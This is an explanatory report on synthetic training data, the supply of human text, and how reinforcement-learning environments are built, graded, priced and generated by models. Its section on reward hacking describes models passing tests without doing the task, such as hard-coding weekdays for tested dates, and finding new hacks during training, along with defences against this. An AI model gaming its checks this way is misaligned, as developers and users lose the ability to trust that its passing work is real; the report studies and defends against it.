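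Training on rephrased web pages alone was no better than training on real web text, and training on synthetic textbooks alone was clearly worse. But with a large data budget, a model trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds real text could reach the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than one trained on real text alone. A model trained on one third textbooks also overtook the one trained on real text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but with two thirds textbooks it fell behind.

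The speed-up is impressive, but it was measured against unfiltered web text. Rewriting messy pages in clear prose and filtering them out both reduce the amount of messy text in the training data, so developers who already filter well should probably expect a smaller speed-up. The 5-to-10-fold gain can't simply be multiplied by Patel and Han's 12-fold gain.

Kang and colleagues then trained about 400 more models to find the best proportion, which settled near 30 percent for rephrased text. They tried nothing between 20 and 50 percent in this search, so the figure is approximate. Other experiments put the best share elsewhere:

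| Study | Models trained | Training tokens | Best share of synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 200 million to 1 billion parameters | 1 to 50 billion | about 30% for rephrased pages |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion parameters | 21 billion | 60 to 80% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) | 3 billion parameters | about 1 trillion | about 12.5% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 6 billion parameters | about 1 trillion | about 25%, the highest share tried |

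Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Measuring loss on ordinary English favours models trained on real text. Niklaus and colleagues used many question-and-answer tests, which favour models trained on text full of questions and answers. The synthetic text also differed. The method in *Continually self-improving AI* doesn't distil a stronger model, so its output can add less to the training data.

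The effect of model size is less clear. Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated a high share of synthetic text slightly less well, while *Continually self-improving AI* found that the larger model benefited from more synthetic text. All of these models are far smaller than frontier models, so the exact percentages are probably of little use to a company like Anthropic.

The advantage of mixing real and synthetic text is better established. Niklaus and colleagues found that every synthetic format they tested did better when mixed with real text, though for mathematics problems the difference was tiny (15.3 against 15.2). Adding real text mainly restored the models' everyday common sense and language understanding, which tables and tutorials did little to teach.

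Kang and colleagues found no decline from rephrased text in a single round of training, which contradicts the claim that any synthetic text does harm. But their poor results with synthetic textbooks resembled the pattern predicted for model collapse. They didn't test several generations of models, each rephrasing pages for the next.

### When public human text runs out

The usual source for the size of the stock of public human text is still the 2024 revision by Villalobos and colleagues. They adjusted their estimates of raw text for low quality and for the usefulness of training on the same text several times. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*,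 from June 2026, still relies on their projection.

The date when the stock of human text is fully used depends heavily on how much text companies train each model on. A smaller model is cheaper to run for customers, so a company may train it on much more text than would give the best score for the training budget. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock would be fully used by 2027 if models were trained on 5 times as much text as that optimum, and by 2025 if they were trained on 100 times as much.

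It is hard to tell how close the frontier companies are to using the entire stock of human text. Open models such as K2-Horizon and Nemotron 3 Ultra train on 15 to 20 trillion tokens. Patel gives a range of tens to hundreds of trillions for frontier models. The top of that range is as large as the entire stock, but those totals include synthetic and repeated text.

Web text grows by about 3 percent a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute*, while the compute that companies use for pretraining grows fourfold. Four times the compute is best used to train a model twice as large on twice as much text. If its training text doubled every year, a company using 20 trillion tokens today would reach 300 trillion in about four years.

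In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. This proved too pessimistic, and they later moved the date to around 2028. They had modelled high-quality text as a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than curated sources, and because web pages are much more plentiful, the estimated supply rose 5-fold. The discovery that models can be trained on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of 2 to 5. These increases came from researchers making better use of existing text rather than from people writing much more, and Greenblatt would say that researchers usually find such improvements.

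Rewriting low-quality pages could extend the supply of training text. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality training set with rephrased low-quality pages, the model's score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. A model trained on the same low-quality pages without rephrasing scored 8.8. Filters currently discard a lot of text like this.

Running out of new text wouldn't stop progress immediately. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, after which the benefit falls quickly. Companies could also make models larger without adding training text, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate could allow up to another 100-fold increase in compute before progress levels off.

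Patel and Han left open whether a developer with limited good text should repeat it or use a model to expand it. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) compares the two approaches using two 8-billion-parameter models, each with 10 billion tokens of real text and a training budget of 40 billion tokens. One model trained on the real text four times. The other trained on it once, along with reasoning that a language model had written about each document. They started out about equal, but the first soon levelled off or improved only slowly, while the second kept improving, especially at mathematics. Some of that improvement is presumably distillation from the model that wrote the reasoning, so it isn't clear how much would remain if the generator were no better than the model being trained.

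## How a reinforcement learning environment works and what people put into it

Developers have to construct most reinforcement learning tasks because there was no existing stock of them comparable to the huge amount of text that pretraining began with. Kourabi and Patel (2026) say in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that this can take a lot of labour. (Patel is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster.) How much of that labour comes from people depends heavily on the kind of task.

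### A coding environment

The date library with the leap-day bug would make a typical coding environment. Its starting state is the unfixed repository in a container, a sealed package that includes the other software the library needs. Installing that software is fiddly, and agents now do most of it. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open model from the company Reflection AI, describes an agent that reads the repository's configuration files, works out a setup and revises it until the tests run. In the pipeline behind *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), people step in only when the agent's setup fails to run. The builders also have to delete the repository's later history, or the model could look up the fix.

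The allowed actions are running commands, reading files and editing them. Engineers design these tools once and use them for thousands of repositories.

The instruction comes from the user's complaint, often after a model has rewritten it. The instruction and the existing code together have to cover everything the tests check. If a test expects a particular error message for 29 February 2023, a date that never existed, the instruction or the code has to make clear what that message should be.

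The grader runs two groups of tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix; one might check that 29 February 2024 was a Thursday. "Pass-to-pass" tests passed before the fix and should still pass, such as one checking that 1 March 2024 was a Friday. Programmers usually wrote these tests for their own use, though the agent in *SWE-Universe* (2026) writes a new test if the originals are awkward to run. The programmer's original fix shows that the task is possible.

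This process eliminates most pull requests. Kourabi and Patel describe a public pipeline, SWE-rebench, that started with 450,000 pull requests and ended with 21,336 tasks, less than 5 percent. Demand for code is so high that, they believe, buyers have acquired defunct startups just to turn their private repositories into environments.

### An office environment

Spreadsheets don't normally come with tests. If the task is to make a pivot table of revenue by region, someone has to supply both a workbook with plausible sales figures and a way to check that the table is correct.

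*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 hand-built computer tasks, many of them in the free office suite LibreOffice. The tasks are for testing models, but a training environment has the same parts. The starting state is a simulated computer, often with the relevant file already open. The model receives a screenshot and responds with mouse and keyboard actions, such as clicking a point on the screen. When it finishes, a script fetches the saved file and checks it. *OS-Omni* (2026), a newer benchmark, also checks the cells and formulas in the saved workbook without checking the clicks, so the model can take any route to the right result.

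Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours on the work, or roughly five hours per task. For each task, preparing the starting state took about one hour, and writing and testing the grader took about two. They spent most of the remaining time finding realistic tasks and rechecking them.

Professional work needs a more elaborate starting state. To build *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Mercor, teams of bankers, consultants or lawyers each acted out a project for 5 to 10 days. They took roles such as partner and associate, and one expert played the customer. Their emails, spreadsheets and slides became the model's working files, 166 per project on average. Experts then wrote the tasks, a correct answer to each, and the criteria another model uses to grade attempts. One of the simplest tasks is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings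 ratio using a share price from one file and earnings from another.

People therefore contribute to the two kinds of environment in different ways:

| Part | Date-library bug | Pivot table |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Programmers wrote the code for their own purposes, and an agent installs it | A person prepares the workbook, and sometimes engineers build a copy of the software |
| Allowed actions | Engineers design one set of tools for many tasks | Engineers choose mouse and keyboard actions or direct commands |
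| Instruction | A user wrote the complaint, and a model may rewrite it | A person who knows the work writes the request |
| Grader | Programmers wrote most of the tests | A person writes the check and the expected result |
| Checking | Mostly software and models, with some human review | Other people attempt the task |

The coding environment is built mainly from work people had already done, whereas most of the office environment has to be commissioned. The table describes common practice, but models can also do much of the work it lists for the office environment.

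### How scores change the model

A common way to turn scores into changes to the model is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). "Policy" is the technical term for the model's way of choosing its next action. GRPO compares each attempt at a task with the model's other attempts at it, which form a group. The result is called the advantage:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

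Suppose the model tries to fix the date library eight times and succeeds twice. A success scores 1 and a failure 0, so the average score is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The training program makes the tokens in the two successes more likely and those in the six failures less likely, roughly in proportion to their advantages.

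| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the task, even though the attempts used just as much computing power.

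A rare success gets a large advantage because the standard deviation is small when nearly all the scores are the same. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias in the method because it gives extra weight to tasks that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

Basic GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the model read the wrong file before fixing the bug, training makes that detour more likely too. This effect should mostly cancel out over many attempts, because failed attempts contain detours as well.

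Partial credit can help when no attempt fully succeeds. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model in Surge AI's simulation of an online shop for computer parts, which has more than 2,500 records of customers, orders and the like. Experts wrote the criteria for each task, and an attempt's score was the share of criteria it met. Two failed attempts could therefore get different scores, so the model could learn from the better one. The model trained on 1,000 tasks with 16 attempts at each, and its pass rate on 150 other tasks in the same shop rose from 25 to 37 percent.

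### Why the difficulty has to be right

If a model has a 2 percent chance of succeeding at a task, the chance that eight attempts include at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15 percent, so most groups of eight would give the model nothing to learn from. With 64 attempts the chance rises to 73 percent. The larger group makes the model more likely to learn something from this task, although a success still takes about 50 attempts on average.

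The people Barber and Denain interviewed gave limits that fit this arithmetic. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A developer might also drop a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time. GRPO could still use such a task, because eight attempts would include both successes and failures 94 percent of the time. But the model has less left to learn from it, and the computing power is probably better used on a harder task.

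A task of suitable difficulty may soon become too easy as models improve. At the start of Beam's training, the model reliably solved about 10 percent of its competitive-programming problems, and by the end about 70 percent. The same happens between generations of models. According to OpenAI, the pass rate of frontier models on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult coding tasks, rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Developers therefore need a steady supply of harder tasks, whether people or models write them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested including some tasks with a current pass rate of zero, because the model may be able to solve them later in the run.

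A pass rate of zero might also mean that the task is broken. The model may be missing a tool, or the instruction may leave out a requirement. The Reflection Team discarded command-line tasks that a strong model failed in all of a set number of attempts, while acknowledging that this didn't prove the tasks were impossible. The rule is easy to apply, but it probably discards some good tasks that a better model could learn from. An expert could save those tasks with a few hours of work.

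### What tasks cost

In early 2026, Barber and Denain published interviews with people at environment startups, frontier companies and smaller AI developers. Several interviewees put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000. A few especially complex software tasks cost around $20,000.

The copy of a website or program in which the tasks take place is a separate expense. Barber and Denain cite a SemiAnalysis figure of about $20,000 for a simple website copy. One interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. A copy can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 300 tasks, these prices would add about $67 or $1,000 to each. A vendor may charge four or five times as much for exclusive use.

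The task prices are about what a few hours of skilled work would cost. *OSWorld* tasks took an average of five hours each. At the rates that Surge's subsidiary advertised, five hours would cost between $125 and $250 for general work and between $375 and $750 for professionals. These figures exclude the vendor's margin and any work on tasks that fail the checks.

The environment company Mechanize argues that AI companies should be willing to pay more for tasks. In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that a company would soon spend about $2,400 on computation for each task. They assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per training run, and five training runs. Saving a few hundred dollars on a task's design is therefore a false economy, because a bad task wastes all of that computation.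 They expected companies to pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits from this conclusion, and its estimate looks high for an ordinary task. The 500,000 tokens were a projection. Mechanize says attempts at frontier tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens at the time, which would bring the cost to $480 over five runs. The $15 was the retail price of xAI's Grok 4. Mechanize argues that retail is the right price to use because the AI company could have sold the computing power to customers, but that is true only if it had enough customers to use it.

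Beam's training provides a rough check on the $2,400 figure. It used 10,500 chips for four weeks, or about 7 million chip-hours, and the team had selected nearly a million tasks for the run. That is about 7 chip-hours per task, which would cost around $70 even at a generous $10 per chip-hour. Many of those tasks were short mathematics problems, and a frontier model would probably cost more to run, so $2,400 could still be right for a long software task at a leading company. But it is a poor guide to the average task in a large run. If computation costs $70 per task, the price of a $1,000 task would be far higher than the cost of using it.

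People also disagree about who should build the tasks. The founders of Mechanize argue in *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) that teaching a model a whole job requires specialists who work on environments full-time for months, rather than short-term contractors. The Reflection Team found that tasks from vendors were hard and of high quality, but expensive. To get enough tasks, it built its own automated pipelines. This suggests that a developer can get most of its tasks without much specialist labour, at least for a model behind the frontier, but the most difficult tasks at Anthropic or OpenAI may still need it.

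### Reward hacking and faulty graders

A model trained by reinforcement learning learns whatever earns a high score, which may not be what the designers wanted. When a model scores well without doing the task, researchers call it reward hacking. For example, if the model can see or guess which dates the tests use, it can add a line to the date library that returns the right weekday for those dates instead of fixing the bug.

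If two of eight attempts pass, one by correcting the leap-year rule and the other by this trick, GRPO gives both the same advantage, +1.73. Training then makes the trick more likely, and the model may also use it on other tasks.

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that resistance to reward hacking was the most important mark of quality, even though models had become better behaved over the previous year. One founder said that getting this right takes "many many iterations".

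The Reflection Team ran the grader in a separate container so the model couldn't tamper with it. Before training on a command-line task, the team had another model try to earn the reward with a wrong or incomplete solution, and removed every task where this worked. During training, a model also inspected the software and command-line solutions that passed, and gave no credit to those it judged to be hacks.

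The model still found new hacks during training, so the team had to keep updating the judge's instructions. Expert human annotators also measured how well the automated checks on command-line tasks worked. Models can do most of the checking, but people still have to find out what those models miss, and they have to keep doing so because the model in training keeps finding new weaknesses in the checks.

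Graders can also reject correct work, which is just as harmful. If two of the eight fixes are correct and the grader accepts only one, the other correct fix gets an advantage of −0.38, the same as the six incorrect fixes, so training makes that correct solution less likely.

Even careful human review misses a lot of these errors. To make the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks and kept only 500. It later audited 138 of the 500, chosen because its o3 model didn't consistently solve them. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4 percent of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. The share among all 500 is presumably lower, since the audit covered the most suspicious tasks, but it would be about 16 percent even if the other 362 were perfect. The benchmark was built to test models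 rather than train them, but its tasks came from pull requests in much the same way as those in training environments.

Mercor had better results with *APEX-Agents*. For 96 of the tasks, an expert who had not worked on the task did it from scratch. These experts found problems in 10 percent of the tasks, all minor, even though the tasks had already been through several rounds of review. This kind of check works well, but an expert has to do the whole task again, which took 1.37 hours on average.

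This helps explain why Barber and Denain's interviewees saw quality control as the main obstacle to growth. A vendor that hires twice as many people to write tasks also has twice as many graders to check. It also has to make sure that its contractors aren't secretly using a chatbot to write the tasks. One founder said that the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality was the only thing keeping the company from making more money.

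### Examples from successful attempts

An environment also produces examples for supervised fine-tuning, because the grader picks out the successful trajectories. If the model fixes the date library once in 64 attempts, GRPO trains the model by comparing that attempt with the 63 failures. Supervised fine-tuning needs only the success, which the developer can give to the same model or a different one to imitate.

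The Reflection Team did this with its own tasks. An earlier version of Beam attempted some of the tasks later used for reinforcement learning, and the team filtered its attempts for correctness and quality. The team then trained the new model to imitate the remaining attempts before starting reinforcement learning. For tasks that involved calling many different tools, the team kept at most three attempts per task, all of which had earned full reward and passed further checks. The further checks were needed because an attempt could reach the right answer after many pointless steps that the model shouldn't copy.

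Other developers, like the K2 Team, use failures. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes turning trajectories into training data partly by teaching the model to recover from mistakes. According to Kourabi and Patel, companies also save trajectories from old runs and use them in later stages such as mid-training, so a website copy bought once can supply data for several generations of models.

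Supervised fine-tuning can be more practical than reinforcement learning when good attempts are easy to produce but a reliable grader is not. One founder told Barber and Denain that companies behind the frontier tend to prefer supervised fine-tuning because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

This makes it hard to separate spending on environments from spending on examples. A successful trajectory is synthetic data, because a model produced it, but it may depend on a task that an accountant wrote and a grader that an engineer spent two hours testing. Vendors often don't know what their customers do with an environment. When Barber and Denain asked one founder how much customers used environments for reinforcement learning versus generating examples to imitate, the founder said it would be "pretty hard to answer".

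## Whether models can build their own tasks and environments

Greenblatt argues that RL environments have improved since 2024 mainly because AI systems do much of the building and researchers have learned what to build. If so, a shortage of experts should matter less each year. Several research groups have published systems in which models do nearly all the building, and their results show how well this works and what people still have to supply.

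### From a website's name to an environment

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, a system that made 1,000 environments for practising with software tools. GPT-5 expanded the names of 100 popular websites into 1,000 descriptions of online services such as shops and travel agencies. Filters removed near-duplicates and sites that only display information.

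Suppose one description is of an online bookshop. GPT-5 first writes ten tasks a customer might want done, such as changing the delivery address on an order that hasn't shipped. It then designs the database of customers, books and orders that those tasks require, and fills it with invented records, including at least one unshipped order. Finally, it writes a program that lets a model look up or change those records. The average environment had 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines of code.

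To grade an attempt, GPT-5 writes code that compares the database before and after it. In this example, the comparison would show whether the right address changed. A judge model then scores the attempt using the comparison and the record of the attempt. Models trained with this combination did better than those trained with the code or the judge alone.

The system runs each piece of generated code and sends any error message back to GPT-5, which gets up to five tries to fix it. This is a weak filter, since a program can run without errors and still do the wrong thing. Two judging models examined 100 of the environments, and one found bugs in 74 percent of them while the other found bugs in 83 percent. Many of the bugs involved unusual inputs, though, and the judges estimated that only 12 to 14 percent of the tasks were impossible.

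The model fees came to about $57 per 100 environments. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a single task at $200 or more, and a simple website copy costs about $20,000. The products aren't equivalent, because Agent World Model's bookshop has no pages to view or buttons to click. But at 57 cents each, a developer could discard nine environments out of ten and still save a lot of money.

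Wang's team used 526 of the environments to train small open models from the Qwen3 family with GRPO, then tested them on three benchmarks unrelated to the generated services. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCL, a test of calling software functions correctly. It also improved from 26.4 to 33.5 on τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, and from 6.7 to 11.2 on a test with real online tools. Training a smaller model on only ten environments made it much worse, probably because it overfitted to them, while training on 100 helped substantially and training on 526 helped more.

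The improvement on BFCL was mostly on easy tasks. Scores rose by 26.7 points on tasks that needed few function calls and by only 1.1 points on those that needed the most.

### Different tests of the same systems

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Agent World Model with their own method in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* and found almost no benefit from training with Agent World Model. On one set of single function calls in a later version of BFCL, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 87.8 before this training and 87.5 after it. In Wang's test, the scores on the set of the same name were 59.6 before and 80.4 after, so Wang's trained model scored lower than Tang's untrained one.

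The likely reason is how each team connected the model to the test. Wang's team made models reach every tool through two general commands, one to list the tools and one to call them. Tang's team used the standard function-call format, which Qwen3 already handled well. Much of the gain in Wang's test may therefore have come from the models learning an unfamiliar format.

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It starts from existing collections of tasks, and a model infers what sort of software each task belongs to and writes that software as a program. To check the program, a second model sends it 100 requests, some deliberately invalid, such as a request to delete a file that doesn't exist, while a third model inspects the code and the results. The team discarded programs that behaved correctly less than 85 percent of the time and kept 191 environments. Each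 environment cost about $1, three quarters of which went to checking.

Song's team reported that the 8-billion-parameter model trained with its method gained 13.0 points on the part of BFCL where a request unfolds over several messages. Tang's team measured a gain of 4.6 points for the method, and Wang's team measured only 1.1. Tang's and Wang's teams were promoting rival methods, but Song's team also had a reason to present its own method well. The method probably helps, but how much is uncertain.

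In Song's own test, supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's attempts produced most of the 13.0-point improvement, and RL added 4.9 points. In a separate run with RL alone, the model gained 8.7 points, so the environments were useful even without examples to imitate. Scores kept rising as more environments were added for fine-tuning, but more slowly after about 20.

*ASTRA* (2026) describes a system that builds RL environments from questions with several parts. A model might break a travel question into four smaller ones, each with a known answer, and write a small program for each that returns the answer. The system keeps a program only if its output contains the right answer. The score for an attempt combines the share of smaller questions solved with the number solved per tool call:

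score = 2 × share solved × solved per call ÷ (share solved + solved per call)

If the model solves three of the four questions in six calls, the two parts are 0.75 and 0.5, and the score is 0.60. Solving the same three in three calls would score 0.86, so pointless calls lower the score.

ASTRA also used descriptions of 19,036 real tools to generate examples for supervised fine-tuning. After both stages, a 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 44.5 to 58.1 on the same multi-message part of BFCL and from 46.1 to 57.7 on two of the three parts of τ²-bench. These gains are large, but the developers measured them themselves, and the experience with the other two systems is a reason to wait for independent tests.

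### Forty-five thousand coding environments

Models can build environments from existing public code instead of writing the software themselves. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) processed about 572,000 pull requests with DeepSeek-V3.2, which installed the software, wrote the test scripts and revised them when they failed. In two weeks, 64 machines produced 45,320 working environments from 12,800 repositories. Construction cost $891,000, or about $20 per environment.

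A working environment can still be useless for training. In one environment, the complaint asked for a check of a full identification code, but the tests accepted its first seven characters. In another, the complaint named the file and the exact text to change, so there was nothing to work out. To find tasks of the right difficulty, the team had another model, GLM-4.7, attempt each one four times and kept those it solved once or twice. This filtering cost a further $576,000 and left about 9,000 environments, bringing the cost per usable environment to about $163. That is only slightly less than the cost of the cheapest human-written tasks, although the people who wrote the original code and fixes worked for free.

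Fu's team then trained two older Qwen models to imitate GLM-4.7's roughly 13,000 successful attempts. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 66.0 percent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 63.4 percent when the team used SWE-rebench's environments instead. The 32-billion-parameter model gained more, solving 62.4 percent with the new environments and 50.2 percent with SWE-rebench's. The team had more than twice as many new environments as SWE-rebench environments, so these differences reflect the number of environments as well as their quality.

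Each doubling of the number of training steps raised scores by roughly the same number of points. Fu and colleagues saw no sign of levelling off and expect more environments to help. But one pass through 13,000 attempts takes only about 100 steps, and the team made five passes. The curve therefore partly reflects repeated training on the same attempts, and is a poor guide to how much another 10,000 environments would help.

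The larger model also improved from 60.4 to 72.6 percent on mathematics problems that weren't part of its training. Some of this gain may come from distillation, since GLM-4.7 is much newer and its attempts include its reasoning.

### A language model as the environment

A developer can also have a language model simulate the environment instead of programming it. If the model in training calls a weather tool for Seattle, the simulator makes up a plausible forecast. Tang and colleagues argue that the forecast doesn't need to be true, because the model is learning to choose the right tool, give it the right city and use the result.

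The TRUSTEE system uses Qwen3-8B to generate the tasks, simulate the user and the tools, and grade the attempts. When the model in training was also Qwen3-8B, its score on BFCL's multi-message tasks rose from 39.9 to 46.4. Gains elsewhere were only about 2 points. This is a cleaner test of self-improvement than the earlier ones, in which a stronger model wrote the tasks or the examples. Qwen3-8B could improve this way because the simulator's prompt included the user's real goal and the tools the task was likely to need, while the model in training had to infer both.

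The system also raised the difficulty as scores improved, for example by making the simulated user's requests vaguer. Starting at maximum difficulty instead produced a score of only 41.5.

Simulated environments have trouble staying consistent. If a shop's simulator confirms a cancellation, it must still treat the order as cancelled ten steps later, whereas a database would keep that record automatically. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which trained simulators predicted about 99 percent of single steps correctly in some highly structured text environments. At that rate, if errors were independent, a 20-step attempt would have an 18 percent chance of containing at least one wrong response. Tang's system avoided much of this problem by keeping conversations short.

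For code, *SWE-World* (2026) uses a model trained to predict a program's result instead of running the program. A 32-billion-parameter coding model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.2 to 52.0 percent after training with this feedback, and then to 55.0 percent after RL. Since nothing has to be installed, a developer can use repositories whose software no longer runs.

### Hand-built environments with unlimited problems

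A single environment can produce any number of tasks if a program generates them. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 such environments by hand for *RLVE*. Such an environment makes its problems harder once the model solves at least 90 percent of the hardest ones it is getting. For example, one environment gives the model a list of numbers to sort and makes the list longer as the model gets better.

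Some environments create a problem from its answer. Finding an integral is hard, but an environment can pick a function, differentiate it and ask the model to integrate the result. The original function is a correct answer, so the environment doesn't have to solve the problem. Similarly, it can make a Sudoku by filling in a grid and hiding some of the numbers.

Zeng's team continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving much on its old dataset of 136,000 problems. Training on the new environments raised its average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.4 points, while three times as much further training on the old problems raised it by 0.5 points. In other experiments, models trained on 256 environments did better on 50 unfamiliar ones than models trained on 16, 4 or 1. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so their advantage must have come from the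 variety of environments.

The team had first tried having leading models build the environments. The models wrote ambiguous instructions and unreliable graders, and often failed to find designs like the one for integrals. This was in 2025, and newer models would presumably do better, but the team concluded that for this project it was worth having people design all 400 environments.

### Models that set their own problems

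In self-play, a model invents problems and learns by solving them. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model invent and solve small programming puzzles. It might write a program that keeps the even numbers in a list and doubles them, along with the input 3, 4, 7, 10. Python runs the program and gets 8, 20. The model can then practise predicting the output, finding an input that gives this output, or working out the program from examples. Python checks the answers, so nobody has to supply a problem or a solution.

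The reward for inventing a puzzle depends on how often the model solves it:

reward = 1 − share of attempts that succeed

In *Absolute Zero*, the model gets no reward for writing puzzles that it always or never solves. Average gains on coding and mathematics benchmarks grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. The training used no example problems, but the starting models had already learned programming and mathematics in pretraining.

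The reward favours puzzles that the model can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues intended it to favour puzzles of moderate difficulty. A puzzle that the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one it solves half the time earns 0.5. An easy way to make a puzzle hard is to make it convoluted.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that this kind of reward does cause trouble in long runs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. For each target problem the model couldn't solve, a second copy of it wrote an easier, related problem as practice. Over time, the practice problems became long and messy. By the end, more than 80 percent of them required proving that at least one of several things was true, and the practice problems no longer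 helped with the targets.

The team fixed this with a third copy of the model, the guide, which scored each practice problem for relevance and clarity. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the 3,323 target problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts at each. The team estimated that self-play would eventually level off about 7 percent above ordinary RL, but it fitted a curve that assumes a ceiling, so the estimate can't show whether one exists. The model also practised on the target problems, so the result shows that self-play can solve a fixed set of hard problems but not how much it helps with new ones.

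Other recent work also finds that simple self-play levels off early:

- *J-Zero* (2026) reports that earlier methods stopped improving within two iterations. Its own method continued through ten by training the judge as well, since a fixed judge eventually couldn't tell good answers from bad ones.
- *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that invented problems soon stop varying in any useful way, even though standard measures of variety in their wording don't detect this. Keeping the problems varied raised an 8-billion-parameter model's scores by 4.4 points on average.
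- Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, found that filtering the problems matters most. With a strict filter, training stayed stable even when the model's only reward was for agreeing with its own other answers. Without the filter, every reward they tried failed.

AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman Go through self-play, but the rules of Go prevented it from inventing bad problems. A model that writes its own exercises has no such restriction, so researchers have to add filters and guides. With these, gains have continued for as many as 200 rounds instead of a few, although the model in the longest run still depended on a fixed set of target problems.

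### What people still supply

Every one of these systems depends on models pretrained on human text. GPT-5 can invent a bookshop's database because it has learned from text about shops and databases. The systems also used some more specific material:

| Work | Material and design that people supplied | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 100 website names | Three tool-use benchmarks |
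| Song and colleagues | Two existing collections of tasks, partly synthetic | Three tool-use benchmarks |
| *ASTRA* | 19,036 tool descriptions and some source texts | Three tool-use benchmarks |
| Fu and colleagues | Code, complaints and fixes from 12,800 repositories | SWE-bench Verified |
| Tang and colleagues | Descriptions of tools from an online marketplace | Two tool-use benchmarks |
| Zeng and colleagues | 400 hand-built environments | 50 unfamiliar environments and six benchmarks |
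| Zhao and colleagues | Three types of puzzle and the Python language | Coding and mathematics benchmarks |
| Bailey and colleagues | 3,323 target problems and the Lean checker | Share of the targets solved |

Very little of this is commissioned expert data, but the table leaves out the researchers' own judgement, which sometimes served the same purpose. Before their main experiment, Bailey and colleagues read through the practice problems from a long trial run, noted their flaws and rewrote the guide's instructions to prevent them. This took only a few people, and their instructions applied to every later problem. Greenblatt would count this work as research, but a company that paid mathematicians to do it might record it as spending on data.

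The open model reports *K2-Horizon* and *GLM-5* each describe more than 10,000 automatically built environments. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), a report on an earlier coding model, says its developers took 6,027 ready-made environments from two research datasets and set up another 3,846 automatically, or 39 percent of the total. Their setup script failed on about 40 percent of the tasks they ran it on.

It isn't obvious that any of these should count as synthetic, since people usually wrote the code inside them. The share of machine-built environments at Anthropic or OpenAI is unknown.

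### Is AI labour making environments better?

Some of the people Barber and Denain interviewed complained that many machine-written environments were useless. Published results are consistent with this. Most of Agent World Model's environments had bugs, and Fu's team kept only a fifth of its working environments. But a high failure rate is compatible with Greenblatt's view as long as failures are cheap and easy to detect. They are easiest to detect in coding, where developers can run the tests on the code before and after a human fix, but a spreadsheet task invented by a model has no human solution to compare against.

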